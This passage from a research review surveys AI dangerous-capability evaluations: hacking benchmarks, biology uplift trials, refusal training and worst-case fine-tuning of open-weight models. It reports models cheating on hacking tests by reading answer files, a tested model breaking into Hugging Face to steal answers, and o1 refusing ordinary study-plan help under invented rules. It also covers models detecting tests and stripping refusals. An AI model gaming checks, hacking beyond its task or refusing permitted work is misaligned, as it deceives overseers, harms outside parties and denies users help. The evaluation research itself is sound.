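These scores are not comparable with the results from May. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives OpenAI's later figure for the same model as 25.95%. The article also gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the 32.1% for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Yet OpenAI said the successor did better on ExploitGym, SecurityBrief UK reported. OpenAI must have changed something about the test,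 perhaps the time limit or the tools. Only scores from the same announcement are safe to compare, and on that basis GPT-6 Cyber solved about 50% more tasks than the model before it.

Smaller developers are catching up with the May results. A Chinese team's security model, trained from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 211 tasks, according to 机器之心's promotional article *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). Mythos Preview solved 157, but the comparison is rough because the article's stated pass rate of 24.3% implies a total of about 868 tasks instead of 898. The result fits a forecast Anthropic made in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

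Cheng and colleagues also described ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In May, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the standard tools. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because its targets have more defences. Even so, OpenAI's specialised model scored only 48.5% on ExploitGym. One likely reason is that some of ExploitGym's 898 flaws may not be exploitable. Wang and colleagues did not have a known solution for every task, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%.

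Outside testers have also found large gains. The security company Irregular tested Astra before release, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI has since built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no weakness planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The cyber safeguards were off, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. Still, AISI's result is stronger evidence of a large, real improvement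 than OpenAI's own percentages, because AISI ran the test itself and sells no model.

A model that is good at hacking can cheat on a hacking test by attacking the test itself. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but did not end it. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how a model that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Scores from tests that are not checked for cheating are probably too high as measures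 of honest problem-solving. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which could raise or lower their scores.

### Comparisons across developers

Most of the results so far concern one or two American companies. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from the United States, China and France that were available by July 2025. The lab defined yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as intolerable levels of risk, and no model crossed a red line.

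Several reasoning models landed in the yellow warning zone for self-replication (copying themselves to other machines) and for deception and scheming. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models, with or without reasoning, belonged in the yellow zone. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that reasoning raises the risk of models acting beyond their instructions, but little to the idea that it had made them dangerous hackers by mid-2025. The hacking result is now out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking contest in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

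A newer comparison found smaller gaps between developers. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) had models attack 100 practice websites and web services without seeing their code. In late November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 each, and Mistral Large 4.0 solved 3. BB Arena sells practice systems for training AI, so it has an interest in showing that its tasks are hard.

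Its ranking may also reflect refusals as much as skill. SecurityBrief UK reported that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. A comparison of public models measures both ability and refusals unless the testers can turn off the safeguards, which few developers let outsiders do.

SecureBio's public dashboard of biology test results covers models from nine companies over more than three years, with identical settings for every model. The best models score above the expert baselines and are still improving, and this trend does not depend on one company's choice of tests.

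### What reasoning, size and tools each add

A reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once, so a higher score does not show that reasoning caused the gain. Some models, however, let the user turn the written reasoning off. Shanghai AI Lab tested three such models both ways on general abilities: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B:

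| Test (score in %) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.2 | 87.1 | 63.7 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.7 | 75.8 | 53.5 | 68.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| GAIA (tasks for an agent) | 56.4 | 60.0 | 33.9 | 26.1 |

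Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming and much less with broad knowledge. On the agent tasks, it helped one model slightly and hurt the other. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, reasoning should matter more for writing an exploit than for recalling facts about a virus. This inference is based on general tests and doesn't account for any effects of reasoning training that remain when the written steps are turned off.

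Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which do not use this kind of reasoning, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised the knowledge score from 48.0% to 73.8% and the mathematics score from 6.7% to 30.0%. Qwen3-8B, about a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama, scored 20.0% in mathematics with reasoning off and 56.7% with it on. Reasoning therefore raised this small model's mathematics score more than a fiftyfold increase in size raised Llama's. Controls based on model size would miss that kind of improvement.

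Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per hacking task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Extra thinking time helps a model much more if it can stay on course, so short tests most underestimate the strongest models' abilities.

OpenAI also compared two models using the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 Linux flaws into working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so with 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The harness cannot explain the difference, but GPT-6 Cyber is both newer and specialised for security, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

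Tools matter too, though on ExploitBench they mattered less than the model. Apart from Mythos Preview, the only model to gain full control did so in 2 of the 41 cases, using a proprietary set of tools. In biology, the best of the 27 models beat the experts on three of the eight tests without tools. Tools may matter more when an agent can run specialised biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents and such software may together have abilities that neither shows alone. An agent could choose the right program, prepare its inputs and interpret the results for someone who lacks the training. The forum therefore wants developers to test models and biological tools together, which a set of written questions like the VCT does not do.

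## Controlled trials of whether the models help people do harm

Controlled trials test whether people can use a model's skills. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then give everyone the same task. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is called uplift.

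Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so each trial uses a substitute, such as a written attack plan, a set of difficult questions or harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills. The results depend heavily on which substitute the researchers choose.

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published trials of attack planning in 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither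 gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models that predate the first reasoning model, so their results are a poor guide to later models.

### The Active Site trial

By the spring of 2025, o3 was outscoring most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such models could help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

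Seventy-seven of them could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

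Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which method, equipment and supplies they needed. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

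Hong and colleagues registered success at all three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The head counts for the single tasks in this table were calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
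| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The main result therefore depends on nine successful people. If two more members of the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also warns that one or two lucky participants could change the outcome.

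The clearest sign of help came in cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among all participants, the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for differences in the models' favour, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Under a stricter analysis, the second result might not have been significant either.

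Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on every step except the final step of molecular cloning. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry over. A statistical analysis of how far each person got put the probability that the models had helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

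### What the 1.42-fold estimate rules out

The success rate on the main measure was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). On this measure alone, the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that also accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

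If 20 in 100 novices can do a laboratory task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 could do it with a mid-2025 model, with an interval of about 15 to 52. A jump to 80 is therefore very unlikely, if the statistical model is sound. But the interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial does not prove that models don't help novices.

The trial was less sensitive than planned. Its designers chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. At the success rates observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

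It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what novices could do outside it. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do each task separately, which was easier than what an attacker would face, since nobody had to obtain supplies or join the steps into one project. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, even on a public forum.

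### Why novices do much better on paper

Novices gained far more in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked under only one of these conditions. The models were from the same period as those Active Site used.

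Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the increase in accuracy. Adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The largest gain on any task in Active Site's laboratory, in cell culture, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8.

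On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

Much of the explanation is probably that a model can do a written task itself, whereas in a laboratory it can only advise. On most of the tests where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, the best model working alone did better than novices using models, so a novice could often have improved by copying the model's answer. A written test also gives credit for each right answer, but a long procedure can fail at a single step.

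The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a virology design task. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, where models would have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

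Active Site's participants may not have used their models as effectively as they could have. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about equipment or a dish of cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have changed the results much.

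Bad advice was also a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It found that many people in the model group who requested the right materials for molecular cloning had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had counted all 56 people who requested the right materials, which gave a rate of 21% and suggested that a lack of hand skills had stopped most of them.

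Choosing the materials was done entirely on a computer, and the models often got it wrong. The people who chose correctly may also have been better than average at lab work, so better advice would not necessarily have brought the others to 41%. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of practical skill was the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect with current models, though only a new trial could show how much larger.

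*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience to prevent it. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle over eight weeks.

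*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five of them with the reasoning model o1. Three of the five with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the model group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The figures for second attempts are unclear, because the paper reports one further success in the control group, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

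Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like theirs should not aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. They would rather observe closely where novices get stuck and how the model responds. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The reanalysis of Active Site's records shows how useful such detail can be. But developers cannot learn from observation alone how many more people would succeed with a model, and rules based on uplift require that information.

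*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from paper and laboratory studies. It recommends separately measuring how well people find information, plan an experiment, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. These measurements might show that the large gains on paper and the small ones in the laboratory are compatible, since models could help a lot with the first few tasks and little with the rest.

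### What forecasters expected

Active Site's result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents predicted what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

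| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists overestimated the novices most, but they also expected the smallest relative gain from the models. The groups of forecasters were small, so these differences may not hold in a larger survey.

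Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After learning the results of the trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Such a modest change after a surprising result would make sense if the forecasters thought that novices with chatbots account for only a small part of the danger, or that better models would soon make the trial out of date.

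Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon. If Active Site repeated its trial with newer models, they expected about 7% of the model group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 forecast looks low now, given how quickly models improved in 2026 and what Rodriguez and colleagues found about their mistakes.

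New models come out faster than laboratory trials can test them. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti wants similar trials about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests of each new model are still a good guide. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it, and this one took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's estimates for two biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million).

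A trial that finishes after a model's release is useful only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Safeguards also take months to build. Righetti therefore argues that companies should have them ready before trial results show they are needed.

### Newer trials of attack planning

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and an outside partner, Nemesys Insights, published a larger planning trial in July 2026. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first three, participants needed to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Each participant was given a fictional attacker's life story, motives, weapon and target, and had to write a plan for that attacker.

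Some participants wrote a plan using only the internet on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. Others took part for one day, in either the internet-only condition or the model condition. Comparing plans written with a model from the start to those written without one shows how much the model helps someone begin. Comparing plans from the first and second days shows how much it improves an existing plan. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

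By one measure, model-assisted plans in all four areas sometimes contained instructions that matched expert teaching. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over the internet only for radiological weapons. Both findings can hold because expert-sounding instructions add little if people can write equally good ones from public sources. A developer that looked only at the quality of its model's answers would have raised an alarm in all four areas.

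Nobody in the trial revised a plan on the second day without a model, so some of the improvement between days could have come from having another day to think rather than from the model's help.

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection reported a trial that compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The trial was too small for statistically significant results, covered one pathogen and included no laboratory work. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

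Reflection wanted to know how much danger its release would add to what was already available. By that measure, a model could give novices much more help than the internet does and still add nothing, if Kimi K3 helps them just as much. This may be the right comparison for a single company deciding whether to release a model. But if every company compares its model with the latest rival, the help available to novices can grow steadily without any one release appearing to add much.

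### Whether experts matter more than novices

Anthropic has run trials with experts as well as novices. Early trials with small groups of novices contributed to its decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. In 2025 it found that biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with models averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

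These are written tasks too, so the gains may shrink in a laboratory. They might shrink less for experts, who can already do the physical work and are better at spotting wrong advice. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a demonstration in which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Molecular cloning was also the one task at which Active Site's novices did slightly worse with models. But OpenAI's project does not measure uplift, because it had no control group of scientists working without the model.

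Some people in biosecurity think trials should focus on experts. Someone who knows what to ask and can judge the answer will benefit from a better model long before a beginner does. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may learn of the danger years after trained people could have exploited it. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

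The main reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If a model raised each of the 300 novices' chances of success from zero to 0.1%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.3. Raising the experts' chances from 10% to 50% would add only 0.08. Some experts could also make a dangerous virus without help, so a model would add little to the risk they pose.

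This calculation depends on whether a model can give a novice any real chance of succeeding. If beginners would still fail to obtain supplies or combine the steps, two tasks that Active Site's trial left out, their large number makes no difference. The calculation also treats everyone as either a novice or a trained expert. People with a biology degree and a particular gap in their knowledge far outnumber PhDs and are much closer to succeeding than Active Site's participants, so they may be the most important group to test.

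The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes between lone attackers, organised groups, insiders and states, rather than only between novices and experts. Lone attackers gain mostly information and help with problems. Organised groups can do more with the same information because their members can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get round checks on who is using a model or a laboratory. States already have capable scientists, so they gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement in a large weapons programme could matter more than a large improvement in a beginner's abilities.

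Trials with experts are harder to run. Experts vary more than novices do, since one may be three years out of a PhD and another may have twenty years in virology, so random assignment can easily produce unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, then compare the two results. Half the experts start with the model and half without it. The two tasks must be equally difficult. Righetti also points out that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research with possible military uses needs closer supervision.

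## Tests of safeguards and the problem of downloadable models

Many of these tests and trials used models with some safeguards switched off, to find out the most help a person could get. The public usually gets models with their safeguards on. Reasoning could strengthen those safeguards, because a model that works through a request may detect a harmful purpose that someone has disguised. It could also make failures worse, because reasoning models tend to give more detailed answers when they comply with a harmful request.

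### Teaching a model to apply written rules

In older kinds of safety training, a model sees many requests with good and bad answers and has to infer the rules behind them. The developer uses written rules to label the examples, but the model never sees the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies, in four steps:

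1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Give it requests together with the rules that apply to them, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A scoring model that can read the rules filters out poor examples.
3. Delete the rules from the requests and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
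4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand, so OpenAI can produce this training material in bulk.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguised a request for a payment method that the police could not trace. In its chain of thought, o1 worked out what the message meant, recognised the trick and went through the relevant policy. It then refused the request.

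In o1's system card, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o on several sets of requests:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmful requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

On the difficult requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.7% to 8%. With images, o1 answered twice as many of the harmless requests, but its share of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%.

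OpenAI wrote the policies, created the difficult test and used an automatic grader. The figures therefore mainly measure how well o1 follows OpenAI's rules on requests that OpenAI thought to include. o1 also differs from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules.

A model can also withhold help because of a rule it has invented. When a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application, o1 decided that this would be cheating and refused. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor on about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses, and it flagged 91 in which the model withheld information because of a policy it had invented.

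### Why many open reasoning models are less safe

Outside researchers have mostly studied open-weight models, with less encouraging results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed work published up to June 2025, found that open reasoning models still answered harmful requests too often and that o1 and o3-mini were safer. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that many open reasoning models comply with harmful requests even when nobody has tampered with the models.

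The survey did not find that reasoning makes models safer overall. DeepSeek-R1 was safer than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, on one set of requests, but on another set it gave harmful answers more often, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Some researchers also found that models gave less harmful answers when they skipped or shortened their reasoning.

How developers convert ordinary models into reasoning models may explain part of this. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open models before and after conversion, which is a fairer test than comparing unrelated models. Conversion raised the average score on one set of mathematics problems from 49.8% to 70.8%. But among models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%.

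Although the converted models became more obliging in some ways, those trained on written examples of reasoning refused to judge 82.7% of short ethical questions under ordinary instructions, up from 0.5% before conversion. Conversion seems to have disrupted their ability to refuse appropriately. Developers usually reward accuracy during this training, and unless they also reward safe behaviour, nothing prevents that behaviour from changing.

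Kini and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far models had drifted from their originals. It is zero when every continuation of a text has the same probability under both models, and grows as the probabilities differ. Models that had drifted further often lost more of their safety behaviour.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) audited nine models. Two small open reasoning models gave unsafe answers about 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for two families of small open models without reasoning. The commercial models were generally safer. However, the results for open models with and without reasoning overlapped, so reasoning alone does not determine how safe a model is. The two worst performers had only 1.5 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about much larger models.

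These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Reasoning can help a model apply safety rules if its developer has taught it the rules and rewarded it for following them. Many developers of open models have done little of this, or their models have lost earlier safety training during conversion.

Harmful material can also appear in the chain of thought when the final answer is safe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to help someone get a banned item past airport security after its reasoning had already covered ways to do it. A user who can read the reasoning gets the information despite the refusal. OpenAI reduces this risk by showing users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but it acknowledges that the summaries could break its rules too.

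Wu and colleagues tested 18 filter models on 5,000 sets of requests, reasoning and answers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Fourteen of the filters scored highest on requests and lowest on reasoning. The filter that was best at judging reasoning scored 84.3 out of 100 on reasoning, 86.1 on final answers and 88.3 on requests. Other filters had much larger gaps, so a developer that shows users the full reasoning cannot assume that a filter built for answers will work equally well on reasoning.

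### What each layer does when another fails

Developers of closed models use safeguards besides refusals. The table shows the main layers of protection and what happens to each when anyone can download the model.

| Layer | What it does | How it helps when another layer fails | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Still protect when the developer turns the filters off for a trusted customer | Remain, but further training can remove them |
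| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers | Can block an answer that the model should have refused | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Account checks | The developer verifies users and looks for suspicious activity | Can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, and let the developer cut off the user | Gone |
| Vetted access | Only approved users get the most dangerous abilities | Limits how many people can exploit a failure elsewhere | Gone |

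Suppose that trained refusals and a filter would each stop 90% of harmful requests on their own. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. But wording that gets past the refusals may also get past the filter. If the filter catches only half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, 5% get through. Safeguards therefore work best together when they rely on different information. Account checks, for example, can use a user's history rather than the wording of one request.

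A second layer of safeguards can also hide a fault in the first. In GPT-6.2 Astra, the filters hid the weak refusals that SecureBio found. Companies that test only the finished product may not learn that one layer has stopped working until another fails.

Refusals may be less reliable when a model operates a computer than when it chats. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to misuse in some computer-use settings. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, the models had in some cases knowingly given small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic found this with new tests, so earlier models may have had similar weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In the same report, the company described the risk as low but not negligible. That assessment mainly concerned harm from the models'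 own actions, so it does not show how serious the misuse risk is.

SecureBio's finding also came from a task in which the model worked as an agent. Both results may occur because safety training contains more conversations than long computer tasks, where each action may look routine. If so, good scores on chat-based refusal tests are weak evidence that the agents companies now sell would refuse harmful requests.

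### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Testing an open-weight model before release to see whether it refuses harmful requests is not enough, because someone can alter the model afterwards. OpenAI tried to account for this before releasing its open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger model that a capable attacker could make. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals and then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

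After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Its biology scores also rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 when both could browse the web. The altered gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

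Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. Mostly, gpt-oss failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

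The study is much better evidence than a refusal test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, since Wallace and colleagues did not train competing open models the same way. But their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined group might have drawn more dangerous capabilities out of the model. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical in small steps, a problem that also affects Reflection's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High.

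### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. This had no clear effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut to its biology data.

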